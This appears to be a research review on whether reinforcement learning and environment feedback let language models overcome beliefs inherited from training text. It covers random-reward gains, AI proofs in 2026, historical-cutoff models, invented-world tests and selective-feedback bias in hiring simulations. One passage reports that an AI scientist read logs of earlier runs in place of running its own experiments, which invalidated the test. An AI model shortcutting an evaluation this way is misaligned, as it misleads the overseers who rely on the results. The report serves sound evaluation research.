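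*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) proposes that developers treat preserving rare answers, reinforcing reliable ones and discovering new ones as separate tasks. Ordinary RL rewards only the final result, so it tends to make answers that are already reliable more likely. Developers could therefore preserve a rare true answer until the model produces it often enough to learn from.

Studies of models' internal workings also give mixed results. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that RL changed what models wrote without reshaping their internal representations of arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 internal features associated with reasoning that were absent early in RL training and present by the end. These were far fewer than the existing features that RL strengthened.

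### Improvement from random rewards

A higher score after RL doesn't prove that the model learned from the reward. Shao, Li and colleagues showed this in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) by rewarding a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at random. Its score on a standard test rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when it was rewarded for correct answers. Models from the Llama and OLMo families gained little or nothing from random rewards.

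Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so the improvement must have come from abilities the model already had. Shao and colleagues suggest that a quirk of the update rule strengthened behaviours that were already common. One of these was working through problems in code, which tended to give this model right answers. Other researchers suspect that Qwen models had memorised some of the test problems during pretraining.

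On this test, the information in the correct rewards accounts for only the remaining 7.7 points. An experiment on false beliefs would need the same control. If a model abandons a myth after RL on real outcomes, researchers should check whether a copy trained on random rewards abandons it too. They should also test several model families, especially since much of the research on this question, including most of Yue and colleagues' mathematics experiments, relies on Qwen.

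### New mathematics in 2026

While researchers debated what RL does to relatively small models, the largest models began to prove results that no human text contained. In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, one of the best-known problems in geometry. The problem is how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among *n* points on a plane. In 1946 Paul Erdős showed that a carefully scaled square grid gives about *n*<sup>1 + *C*/log log *n*</sup> pairs, where *C* is a constant and the term *C*/log log *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. He conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better.

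The model found arrangements with at least *n*<sup>1 + δ</sup> pairs, where δ stays fixed as *n* grows. The mathematician Will Sawin later refined the result, showing that δ can be 0.014. OpenAI (2026) reports that the model was general-purpose, with no training aimed specifically at mathematics and no added system for searching proof strategies.

Most experts had believed the conjecture. In Alon, Bloom and colleagues' *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), Timothy Gowers writes that he had thought about the problem a little, but "it never occurred to me to try to disprove it". Thomas Bloom explains that others had missed the answer because finding it required spending serious time trying to disprove something Erdős believed, pursuing an unpromising generalisation of his grid, and knowing enough of a distant branch of number theory to finish the argument.

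Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the length of the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. He points out that the hint "look for a counterexample" gives more information to someone who expects the conjecture to be true. For example, it is a one-bit hint for an expert who is equally likely to look for a proof or a counterexample, but nearly seven bits for one who would look for a counterexample only one time in 100. The training text had made looking for a counterexample unlikely, but trying it took little effort, and many of the ideas needed afterwards were already in published work.

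In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which describes where a function closely connected to the prime numbers equals zero. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets software check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checking programs. The proof is so long that nobody yet knows whether it contains the kind of new principle that Zahavy believes language models can't produce.

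### A new proof is not always a changed belief

The Riemann hypothesis is poor evidence that AI can overturn claims in its training text, because mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true. A model that repeated the prevailing view would have reached the correct conclusion, although the text made the argument for it hard to find.

The unit distance result is much better evidence, because the model reached a conclusion that most experts thought was false. But the literature called the experts' view a conjecture, and Erdős had offered $500 for either a proof or a disproof. A medical myth usually appears as fact, with no invitation to refute it. A mathematical counterexample also settles the question without a measurement, while evidence about a treatment may remain ambiguous for years.

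The clearest case of inherited error in this work is Claude's judgement of its own abilities. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had improved a result related to the Riemann hypothesis, raising the proven minimum share of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros that lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Claude at first doubted it could make progress, and Anthropic thinks it may have learned this doubt from text about the difficulty of open problems and the limits of AI. The staff member running the project, who is not a mathematician, helped it past this doubt mostly with messages such as "keep going".

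Encouragement changed what Claude did during those sessions without further training, but it doesn't seem to have removed the pessimism from later models. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an exchange from around the time of the announcement in which Claude put the chance of such an effort succeeding within 40 days at 0.05% and called any estimate above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.

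### What made these results possible

OpenAI's announcement of the unit distance result doesn't separate RL's contribution from pretraining's. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, three OpenAI researchers credit general-purpose RL on hard-to-verify tasks for an earlier gold-medal score on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

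Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, puts more weight on pretraining. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argues that other methods are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. His measure, log-perplexity, is the quantity pretraining minimises, calculated on text the model has not seen. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-4 scored about 0.91 on OpenAI's current test, and the first model to produce groundbreaking mathematics scored about 0.76. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that this measure has improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

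The timing fits Pachocki's account, but the same models may also have had better RL or used more computing power when answering. A more direct test would be to give a base model and its RL-trained version the same unsolved problems and the same number of attempts.

Pretraining and RL may also depend on each other. If better pretraining raises the chance of a right answer from 0.1% to 5%, the learning signal for RL becomes nearly 48 times stronger. A model that has learned more from human text could use RL to move further beyond it, which complicates Silver's case for abandoning human data.

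People and repeated attempts contributed too. Claude tried 650 ideas without success before its August result, then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself that tested ideas and checked one another's work. In the statement Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge says he chose the line of attack on the Riemann hypothesis and found the right setting for it, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. OpenAI acknowledges that for some of its submissions to First Proof, another mathematics challenge, people chose the best of a few attempts.

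Making many attempts works well in mathematics when software can recognise a correct proof, because only one attempt needs to succeed. A model that finds a correct proof once in 1,000 attempts is then extremely useful. But a patient who asks about a cancer myth usually gets a single answer, so a truthful answer on the 500th attempt would be little help.

### Making rare answers easier to find

One remedy is an exploration bonus, an extra reward for trying something unusual. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, used one to train a model that proposes changes to the way other language models learn. The model makes several proposals at a time, and those with rarer approaches get a larger bonus. If seven of eight proposals take the same approach, each of the seven scores 1/7 for rarity before scaling, and the eighth scores 1. A repeat of an earlier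 proposal earns less than any valid new one.

Testing every proposal by training a language model would have cost more than $16 million for a typical run of 25,600 proposals, so another language model predicted most of the results. Lin and colleagues periodically tested the highest-rated proposals by training language models, and gave the predictor the results. Without these tests, the predictor's rankings eventually became worse than random. On new tasks, the model's proposals had made results worse on average before training, but afterward they produced larger average improvements than GPT-6 Sol's.

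Lin and colleagues scale the bonus by how much the predicted rewards vary within a group, so it disappears when every proposal has the same predicted reward. This is unlikely with detailed predictions of how much a change will help. But with simple right-or-wrong rewards, eight wrong answers would get no bonus, however different they were, which is a problem when right answers are rare. A fixed bonus would avoid this, but it might also reward the model for producing eight different useless answers.

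Written feedback can make right answers common enough for RL to reinforce. Song and colleagues have a model answer a question, read a critique and try again. They then train it to give the improved answer to the original question without seeing the critique. If the critique raises the chance of a right answer from 0.1% to 50%, a group of eight second attempts will almost always include one for the model to learn from.

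The standard way to learn from answers produced under different conditions is to weight each one by its probability under the original conditions divided by its probability under the new ones. In this example, the right answer would get a weight of 0.001 divided by 0.5, or 0.002, and the average learning signal would fall back to *p*(1 − *p*), or about 0.001. Without this correction, the average signal is about 0.5. Song and colleagues found that training worked better without it, although the update then no longer follows the original objective exactly.

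Methods that use critiques have beaten standard RL on reasoning puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing. A critique can also pass the critic's errors on to the model. A compiler's error message is fairly reliable, but a doctor who believes a medical myth could steer the model away from a correct answer it had already found.

Developers can also start with easier problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training in a suitable order can take a model beyond what its base model could do. This can correct a false belief only if the skills learned on the easier problems also help with the question the training text got wrong.

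Search outside a language model can find an answer that the model would almost never produce in a single attempt. Suppose a proof needs ten steps, and the model gets each one right half the time. It will produce the whole proof about once in 1,000 attempts. If software can check each step separately, the search needs about 20 attempts at single steps, two for each. The model can then learn from what the search finds, as AlphaGo Zero did.

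That saving depends on quick, reliable checks of unfinished work, which a health assistant would rarely have.

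## Tests with historical training data and invented laws of nature

A language model that gives a surprising right answer may have worked it out or read it somewhere. An experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how much this matters. A model with 20 billion parameters had to say which of two rival theories was a reinterpretation of the evidence. One pair was Einstein's relativity and Lorentz's earlier theory, which kept the ether, the medium that light was supposed to travel through. The model was right 87% of the time with the usual names, but 48% of the time, about the same as guessing, when neutral labels replaced them.

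Relativity was the exception, which the model still picked every time because it could recognise the formula from the algebra. Recall may not explain the whole drop, since names also helped with two examples the researchers made up, where accuracy fell from 83% to 25% without them. Still, the result is a good reason not to credit a model with a discovery that its training text describes.

A historical model, trained only on text from before a chosen date, avoids this problem. Researchers can also put a modern model in a simulated world whose laws differ from ours, so that what it has read about nature is wrong there. This is closer to Silver's story of the flat-earthers. Both kinds of experiment mostly concern false beliefs about nature, so they reveal little about social prejudice.

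### Models whose reading stops in the past

In early 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested a test for advanced AI. According to *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), researchers would give a system all the knowledge from before 1911 and see whether it could produce general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The 1911 cutoff makes the test easier, because Einstein published the idea behind his lift thought experiment in 1907. The system could therefore read about the leap that Zahavy thinks language models can't make.

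*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) mentions a recent attempt at this kind of test, Michael Hla's Machina Mirabilis, which used an even earlier cutoff. Hla trained a 3.3-billion-parameter model on about 22 billion tokens (words and parts of words) from before 1900, then used RL on physics puzzles. The model's answers occasionally contained the right idea, but Hla doubts that they reflect understanding.

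The reward is a bigger problem than the modest result. A language model that already knew modern physics graded the answers, so each grade passed on a little of what physicists learned after 1900. Picking the best of eight answers, for example, can convey up to three bits of information, and RL accumulates such hints over many rounds. Even if the trained model had derived relativity in full, the result wouldn't have shown that a system can learn it from the world. That would require rewards based on measurements, such as the speed of light in different directions or the colours that a hot furnace gives off.

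Historical models are also weak. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) introduced one called TypewriterLM and compared it with several others on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. Guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Text ends | Parameters | Training text | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900, Hla's base model | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 22 billion tokens | 36.7% |
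| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion tokens | 43.3% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 55.8% |

Qwen3-4B, a modern model with only 4 billion parameters, scored 77.4%. The comparison is a little unfair because some of the questions rely on modern knowledge or terms. But if a model does poorly at school science, its failure to discover relativity is almost no evidence of the limits of learning from text or reward.

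The quality of the text is partly to blame. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) reports that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books learns only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of them. Simple cleaning raises this to about 70%. The paper estimates that enough historical text exists to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Failures by such a model would be easier to interpret.

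Levine and colleagues also tried a test that needs no modern grader. They showed Talkie and smaller historical models a few short programs in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, and gave them 100 attempts at each new programming problem. The historical models did far worse than models trained on the web, though they improved slowly with size. All their correct programs were either one line long or small changes to an example. For instance, given a function that shifts each letter five places forward in the alphabet, Talkie changed a plus sign to a minus to write the function that shifts them back.

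That is a modest but real step beyond the training text, because nobody in 1930 had written any Python. But Talkie didn't have to overcome an inherited error, since its training text contained nothing about Python. Its social biases would be a better test of whether feedback can correct such errors. Levine and colleagues warn that Talkie's output reflects the values of its sources and can be offensive, so researchers could train it on real outcomes and see which prejudices remain. Neither Levine's group nor Luo's reports such an experiment.

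### How later knowledge leaks in

A historical model is useful only if it contains no later information, and this is hard to guarantee. Libraries misdate some books, and old books also come with modern introductions, footnotes and catalogue entries. An earlier version of Talkie, with 7 billion parameters, could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list some of his laws, although its training text was supposed to end in 1930. The 13-billion-parameter version still has some information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War.

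Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' notes from their books, then checked the result with descriptions of 2,344 historical events. They measured the log-probability, which pretraining optimises, that models assigned to each description. Historical models assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of events after their cutoff, while Meta's Llama 3.1 assigned about the same probabilities for every period. Most later knowledge therefore seems to be missing from the historical models. But one leaked paragraph about relativity could spoil a test of whether a model can discover relativity, while hardly changing an average over thousands of events.

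Modern influence can also enter through post-training. To turn Talkie into a chatbot, Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its answers. After this training, the 7-billion-parameter version wrote in listicles, the numbered lists popular on websites. If a judge can accidentally pass on a modern writing style, it can probably pass on modern beliefs too.

TypewriterLM's training was stricter, because its example answers could contain only words from a passage written before 1914, plus a short list of common words such as "the" and "this". Claude Opus still wrote the instructions that went with the first thousand answers, though human reviewers checked the instructions for later knowledge.

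Telling a modern model to pretend that the year is 1913 would be much easier than training one on historical text, but *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that this doesn't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only indirectly linked to the question. For example, a model asked about the prospects for peace in Europe might avoid mentioning the First World War but still give a gloomier answer because it knows about the war.

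### A model raised on Earth-centred astronomy

De Bernardis (2026), in *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models*, came close to building Silver's flat-earther, but with the false belief that the Earth stands still at the centre of the universe. De Bernardis trained a 110-million-parameter model on general English text, with modern astronomy filtered out, and then on astronomical works from before Copernicus. Another language model labelled 1,680 passages written by each version.

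| Passages that | Before the old astronomy | After |
|---|---|---|
| mention the Earth moving | 8.3% | 5.7% |
| clearly assert that it moves | 4.2% | 3.3% |
| put a still Earth at the centre | 3.3% | 1.9% |
| discuss astronomy without taking a clear position | 41.0% | 54.8% |

Training on Ptolemy and Aristotle made the model's writing vaguer but didn't make it support their view more strongly. The output used more of their cautious phrasing, such as "it would seem". The few claims that the Earth moves aren't evidence of rediscovery. About 94% of the passages were only partly coherent, and the claim that "the whole earth moves on its axis" appears in a muddled account of Saturn and Jupiter.

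The idea of a moving Earth might also have come from the books. Ptolemy and Aristotle both discuss it in order to reject it, and a filter designed to catch modern astronomy could easily miss such passages. The general text also included fairly recent literature, because there isn't enough medieval writing to train even a small model.

For RL, however, a rate of 3.3% would be quite promising. Assuming independent samples, about 24% of groups of eight answers would include at least one clear claim that the Earth moves, which a reward could then reinforce. Finding a reward that favours this claim would be harder. As with Newton's laws in 1907, a reward for accurate forecasts would have done little to favour the newer theory, because Copernicus's system was not clearly more accurate than Ptolemy's.

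De Bernardis also fine-tuned a modern model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the same old texts. The share of answers that explained the sky in premodern terms rose from about a third to about two-thirds, and the share that put the Earth at the centre rose from 8.2% to 15.9%. Among the premodern answers, though, the Earth-centred share stayed at about 24%. De Bernardis concludes that fine-tuning mostly changed how often the model adopted the old framework, and had less effect on its claims within that framework. However, the share of premodern answers with a moving Earth fell from 12.7% to 2.2%, so some of those claims did change.

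If correction works the same way in reverse, a model rewarded for accurate answers might still describe celestial spheres when asked in medieval language. De Bernardis didn't test this, because neither model received feedback about the sky. The study covers only what Silver's flat-earther might learn from books.

### A particle theory learned without physics text

*Autonomous Discovery of Particle Physics Theories from Experimental Data* (Alexander, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes ALBERT, a 25-million-parameter model developed at Brown University. ALBERT was not trained on physics papers. It writes theories in a formal language of about 200 symbols, which stand for things like particles, forces and symmetries. It learned this language by predicting the next symbol in 100,000 randomly generated theories.

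RL then rewarded ALBERT for theories that passed three consistency checks and agreed with a measurement from the Large Electron–Positron Collider (LEP) near Geneva. The researchers gave it the particles known before 1990, which left out the top quark, the tau neutrino and the Higgs boson. LEP didn't have enough energy to produce a top quark. But the top quark slightly affects the mass of another particle, the W boson, which LEP could measure. The mismatch between a theory and this measurement is

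$$\chi^2 = \left(\frac{m_W - 80.447}{0.042}\right)^2$$

where *m<sub>W</sub>* is the mass that the theory predicts, 80.447 is the measured mass and 0.042 is the uncertainty in the measurement, all in GeV, the unit physicists use for particle masses. A smaller mismatch earns a larger reward.

After trying 320 theories, ALBERT had found six that worked. All six contained a particle with the top quark's properties, and the best had a mismatch of only 0.13. ALBERT estimated the top quark's mass at 178.9 ± 5.0 GeV, compared with the modern value of 172.5 GeV.

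This reward, unlike the one in Machina Mirabilis, didn't come from a grader that had the answer. But the measurement contributed less than the headline result suggests. Alexander and colleagues explain that the consistency rules determine what kind of particle is missing, while the W boson's mass only helps determine how heavy that particle is. Physicists wrote those rules and designed the language to express only theories of the accepted type. The researchers estimate that there are more than 10<sup>50</sup> possible theories, so a search of 320 could succeed only because so much physics was already built in.

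ALBERT could therefore add a particle but couldn't change the framework, which Zahavy thinks a scientific revolution requires. Its training theories were also random, so it had no learned false theory to overcome. The experiment is good evidence that reward can lead a model to a truth absent from its training data, but weaker evidence that reward can correct a falsehood the model learned from that data.

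### Worlds with invented laws

Invented worlds test whether a model can set aside what it learned from its training data. Rowstron and Chadha (2026), of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), tested an AI scientist called Albert in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* It is unrelated to the Brown system of the same name. ARIA's Albert uses existing language models, with no extra training, to investigate simulated worlds.

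There are five worlds, covering chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and cause and effect. Each has about five hidden rules that would be completely atypical on Earth. ARIA keeps the rules secret so that they don't end up in the training text of future models. Albert can use between three and six simulated instruments, and it works as follows:

1. An "explorer" makes some initial observations.
2. A "theorist" reads the results so far and proposes several hypotheses, with an experiment for each.
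3. A "director" chooses which hypothesis to test, or decides that the theory is complete.
4. A "technician" runs the experiment, and the process returns to the theorist.

Language models fill all these roles, and a run can last up to 24 hours. GPT-5.5 found all five rules of the chemistry world, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the world of cause and effect, Gemini found every rule and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five rules in ecology, genetics or physics, and those worlds included some rules that no model found. Scores had risen steeply over the previous six months, so these June 2026 results probably understate what newer models can do.

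This is fairly strong evidence against the view that language models can only repeat or slightly rearrange laws they have read. But Rowstron and Chadha scored the models generously. They counted only the best of each model's three runs in each world and took no points away for false rules. A model could discover three real rules, add two laws from Earth that don't hold in the simulated world, and score as well as a model that found the same three rules and rejected both laws. The score leaves out the errors that matter most for inherited bias. Rowstron and Chadha acknowledge this and want to add penalties.

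The researchers also found a new form of leakage. When Albert had access to the logs of earlier runs, it sometimes tried to read them instead of doing its own experiments. This was a sensible way to get the answer, but it invalidated the test, so the researchers had to isolate each run from the others.

Recording a model's first guess separates old knowledge from new evidence more cleanly. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) has a language model write a program that describes how a small grid world works, then revise it using what happened there. In a world with lava, the success rate rose from 8% with the first guess to 83% after the full process. In a world where the first guess was fairly good, it rose only from 49% to 60%. Eight out of ten runs in that second world recovered some of its unstated rules exactly, but the researchers don't count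 this as learning because the model may have favoured those rules from the start.

Success in invented worlds may not carry over to real science, because the designers of these worlds know that a short set of rules exists and that the available instruments can reveal it. AI systems might find the laws of invented worlds but make no comparable discoveries in our own. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* suggests that this could be partly because the laws physicists haven't yet found are too complicated or impossible to test.

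### Where a new belief is kept

ARIA's experiments didn't change any model's parameters. Albert kept its discoveries in its notes and in the text it was reading, so without those notes the same model would go back to assuming Earth's chemistry. Similarly, a flat-earther model could work out in one conversation that the Earth is round and start the next assuming that it is flat.

RL changes a model's parameters, so what the model learns can affect every later conversation. This makes corrections last, but the model can also apply a lesson where it doesn't hold. For example, training a model on the rules of ARIA's chemistry world might make it worse at real chemistry.

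A system can also keep its corrections in a permanent record outside the model. *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that expects a compound to be stable up to 120°C and finds that it breaks down at 100°C. The agent writes down a possible rule about heating the compound and looks for ways to test it. The rule can influence decisions only after it holds in tests separate from the original observation, and later failures can narrow or remove it.

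The researchers compared EvoBelief with a matched system that couldn't use learned rules. On simulated household tasks, GPT-5.4 succeeded 76% of the time with EvoBelief and 45% without it. In a simulated reactor laboratory, EvoBelief solved 83% of the normal problems and 58% of the harder ones, while the comparison systems solved none.

EvoBelief makes predictions, checks them and records what it learns, without using RL to change the language model. This supports Silver and Sutton's view that contact with an environment can correct a model's predictions, but it suggests that reward isn't always necessary. The correction depends on keeping the record, since without it the same language model would still predict that the compound would survive at 110°C.

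### Do models overreact or refuse to change?

All these methods depend on the model paying attention to what it observes. Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether it does.

In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave five leading models laboratory problems, such as finding the best ingredients for a chemical reaction. Each model proposed a batch of experiments, received results from a table of existing data, and then proposed another batch, for ten rounds. In one version, the model saw the real chemical names. In another, it saw generic labels for most ingredients, along with their chemical properties. In a third, it saw things like cars, trees and birds in place of the ingredients, so chemical knowledge was no help.

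The researchers then estimated how strongly the models believed in each ingredient, and how those beliefs changed. Someone who expects to be less confident tomorrow should be less confident today, so a rational person's current belief shouldn't predict the direction of the next change. One way to check this is to fit the equation

$$b_{t+1}-b_t = c + M\,b_t + \varepsilon$$

Here *b<sub>t</sub>* is the probability, after round *t*, that an ingredient belongs in the best recipe, *c* is a constant and ε is noise. For a rational agent, the slope *M* should be zero. A positive *M* is a sign of entrenchment, because strong beliefs tend to get stronger. If *M* is negative, strong beliefs tend to weaken, which is a sign that earlier results had pushed them too far. For example, if beliefs of 80% fell by 12 points on average and beliefs of 20% rose by 12 points, *M* would be −0.4.

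The pooled slope was negative in every round and in all three versions. The models' beliefs moved about three times as far after the first results as they did later. Akke and colleagues conclude that the models overreact to new data and that entrenchment doesn't explain their mistakes.

A model that started with a confident false belief and corrected it perfectly would also produce a negative slope, so the slope by itself doesn't prove overreaction. The version with cars and trees is more convincing because the model had no beliefs about chemistry to correct. In either case, the models were clearly not sticking to what they had read.

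Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, found what looks like the opposite in simulated households. An agent would see a knife on a table and then go looking for a knife. The researchers collected 100 cases in which an agent had ignored something it had just observed, and tracked its belief by asking yes-or-no questions. The agent had no strong belief before acting, but held a strong, mistaken one after acting, even before it saw the result. Seeing the result changed that belief only slightly, and on average it stayed wrong. The researchers call this "belief inertia".

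Agents trained by imitation and agents trained by RL both behaved this way, so rewarding success hadn't eliminated the problem. Agents did better when they had to write down what they expected, compare it with what they saw, and then update their beliefs. Adding this routine to RL raised the share of tasks that a 3-billion-parameter model completed in one set of unfamiliar households from 71% to 79%.

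Both results can be right. Wang and colleagues deliberately selected cases in which an agent had ignored an observation, while Akke and colleagues measured average behaviour across 1,350 runs. The household agents that Wang and colleagues trained were also much smaller than the models in the laboratory study. The laboratory models received their evidence as a list of results and had to use it to choose their next experiments, whereas a household agent could overlook one sentence in a long record of its actions.

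The two studies also involved different kinds of belief. The household agent's mistaken belief was an expectation it had just formed about its own action. Wang and colleagues didn't trace it to the training text, so belief inertia isn't direct evidence that inherited beliefs resist correction. The laboratory study comes closer to testing inherited beliefs, because the models started the task with real chemical knowledge. But that knowledge was helpful on average, so the study is weaker evidence about what happens when the training text is badly wrong.

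Akke and colleagues did find a few biases that survived. In one problem, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 consistently avoided the best ligand, a molecule that attaches to the metal catalyst and changes how it works. They did so with or without written reasoning, and even with help from a statistical tool. The models mentioned exploration in their reasoning 92% of the time, but they usually chose experiments close to those they had already seen. Even a model that reacts strongly to new data can't learn that a ligand works if it never tries that ligand.

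## How learning only from one's own choices creates new biases

Feedback is selective when it arrives only for the options a learner chose. An employer who rejects an applicant never sees how that person would have done the job, and a chemist who leaves out a ligand learns nothing about it. A weather forecaster, by contrast, finds out whether frost came regardless of the forecast. The agents that Silver and Sutton describe would mostly receive selective feedback, because they would learn from the results of their own actions. Such feedback can keep an inherited bias alive, and it can also create a new one that isn't in any human-written text. Most of the evidence is about social prejudice.

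### A false belief from accurate observations

Suppose an employer hires from two groups, and 60% of the people in each would succeed at the job. The employer tries one person from each group and from then on always hires from the group with the better record. The chance that one of the first two people succeeds and the other fails is

$$2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.48$$

In that case one group starts with a record of 100% and the other with 0%. The favoured group's record will drift down towards 60% as the employer hires more of its members, but it can't reach zero because it already includes a success. The employer therefore never hires from the other group again and goes on believing that its members can't do the job, even though every observation behind this belief was accurate.

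A gentler starting assumption hardly helps. Suppose the employer starts by counting one imaginary success and one imaginary failure for each group. A single failure then lowers a group's estimated success rate to 33% instead of zero, and a single success raises it to 67%. The favoured group's estimate has only about a 4% chance of ever falling below 33%, however many of its members the employer hires.

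The mistake harms only the rejected group. Because both groups succeed equally often, it doesn't reduce the employer's number of successful hires, so even a perfectly measured reward gives no reason to correct it. If 80% of the rejected group would instead have succeeded, the employer would be losing 20 successes in every 100 hires without any sign of it.

### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this kind of error the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but won't sit on a cold one either. They used it to explain why people and organisations seem to dislike risk and resist change. Those people and organisations may simply have stopped trying things that went badly once.

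The effect makes a learner too pessimistic on average. If its estimate of a group is too high, it keeps choosing that group and discovers the error, but if the estimate is too low, it stays away and the error remains. In the 48% of cases where the employer gets stuck, the average belief about the two groups ends up at about 30%, half the true figure. Denrell points out in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that this happens even if the learner only chooses an option less often when it looks worse, rather than avoiding it completely, because the learner then gathers less of the evidence that could correct a low estimate.

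### How people come to see differences that don't exist

An employer who gives up on a whole group after one bad hire is careless. In *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result from Locally Adaptive Exploration*, Bai, Fiske and Griffiths asked whether a sensible learner would also form false stereotypes. They treated meeting people as a bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which someone repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs.

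Their simulated learner used a standard method called Thompson sampling. After *S<sub>k</sub>* successes and *F<sub>k</sub>* failures with group *k*, its belief about that group's success rate θ<sub>*k*</sub> is

$$\theta_k \sim \text{Beta}(1+S_k,\; 1+F_k), \qquad \text{with mean } \frac{1+S_k}{2+S_k+F_k}$$

The Beta distribution describes how plausible each success rate between 0 and 100% is. It starts flat, with a mean of 50%. One success raises the mean to 67%, and a second raises it to 75%. In every round, the learner draws a random rate from each group's distribution and chooses the group with the highest draw. A group it knows little about can still produce a high draw, so the learner keeps exploring, and in the long run the method earns close to the best possible reward.

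Bai and colleagues simulated 40 rounds with four groups, each of which helped the learner 90% of the time. The learner settled on one group and underestimated the others, even though the method was working correctly. The method explores only enough to find a rewarding group, and all four were equally rewarding.

Two online experiments with 2,404 people gave similar results. Participants visited a fictional city and chose people from four invented groups to help with a small business, earning a cent each time someone helped. In the main version, every group helped 90% of the time. Participants in the larger experiment chose their favourite group about 20 times in 40 rounds and their least favourite about six times. On average, they thought the best-regarded group would help 84% of the time and the worst-regarded 52%. When the computer instead arranged ten meetings with each group, those averages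 were 90% and 68%. Luck explains some of that 22-point gap, because ten meetings is a small sample, but free choice widened it to 32 points.

Other participants made no choices and watched a replay of someone else's game. Their estimates were at least as far apart as those of the participants who chose, so a lopsided sample can mislead even someone who didn't choose it. An AI system that learns from an employer's old hiring records is in a similar position, because other people's choices determined its sample.

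In the version closest to inherited bias, some participants first read a rumour that one group was wealthy and generous. Their estimates of the four groups ended up even further apart, though the groups behaved identically. Experience didn't correct the rumour, presumably because people acted on it and met the praised group more often. Participants were more accurate when the groups did differ, with success rates from 10% to 90%. Selective feedback therefore distorted estimates most when the groups were equally good and any stereotype about them was false.

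### Language models playing the same game

In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave language models a hiring version of this game. The model advises the mayor of the same fictional city. In each of 40 rounds, it sees a vacancy and four applicants, one from each invented group, recommends one, and then learns whether the hire succeeded. The jobs fall into four types, based on how much warmth and competence people associate with them. Doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors each belong to a different type. The model isn't told that every applicant has a 90% chance of success at every job.

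The models learned only within a conversation, from a record of earlier hires included in their input. Their parameters never changed, so the experiment tests learning from experience but not training by RL.

Wu and colleagues measured how strongly each model sorted the groups into different jobs. If *p<sub>gj</sub>* is the share of group *g*'s hires that went to job type *j*, their stratification index is

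$$\text{SI} = \log_2 4 - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{g} H_g, \qquad H_g = -\sum_{j} p_{gj}\log_2 p_{gj}$$

averaged over 30 runs. It is 0 if every group gets an even mix of jobs and 2 if each group gets only one type. An index of 1 would result if every group's hires were split evenly between two types, and the last column of the table converts the other scores in the same way.

| Who chose | Stratification index | Roughly how many job types each group gets |
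|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.25 | 3.4 |
| Human participants | 0.84 | 2.2 |
| Qwen 2.5-72B, with written reasoning | 0.89 | 2.2 |
| Average of the leading models tested | 1.39 | 1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 | 1.2 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 | 1.1 |

The groups' names don't explain much of this. A group that became the doctors in one run often became the janitors in another, which suggests that the models were generalising from early successes. When Wu and colleagues gave the models single vacancies with no history, the models' choices showed almost no pattern. Claude Sonnet 4 is a partial exception, because its assignments were more similar across runs when it didn't write out its reasoning.

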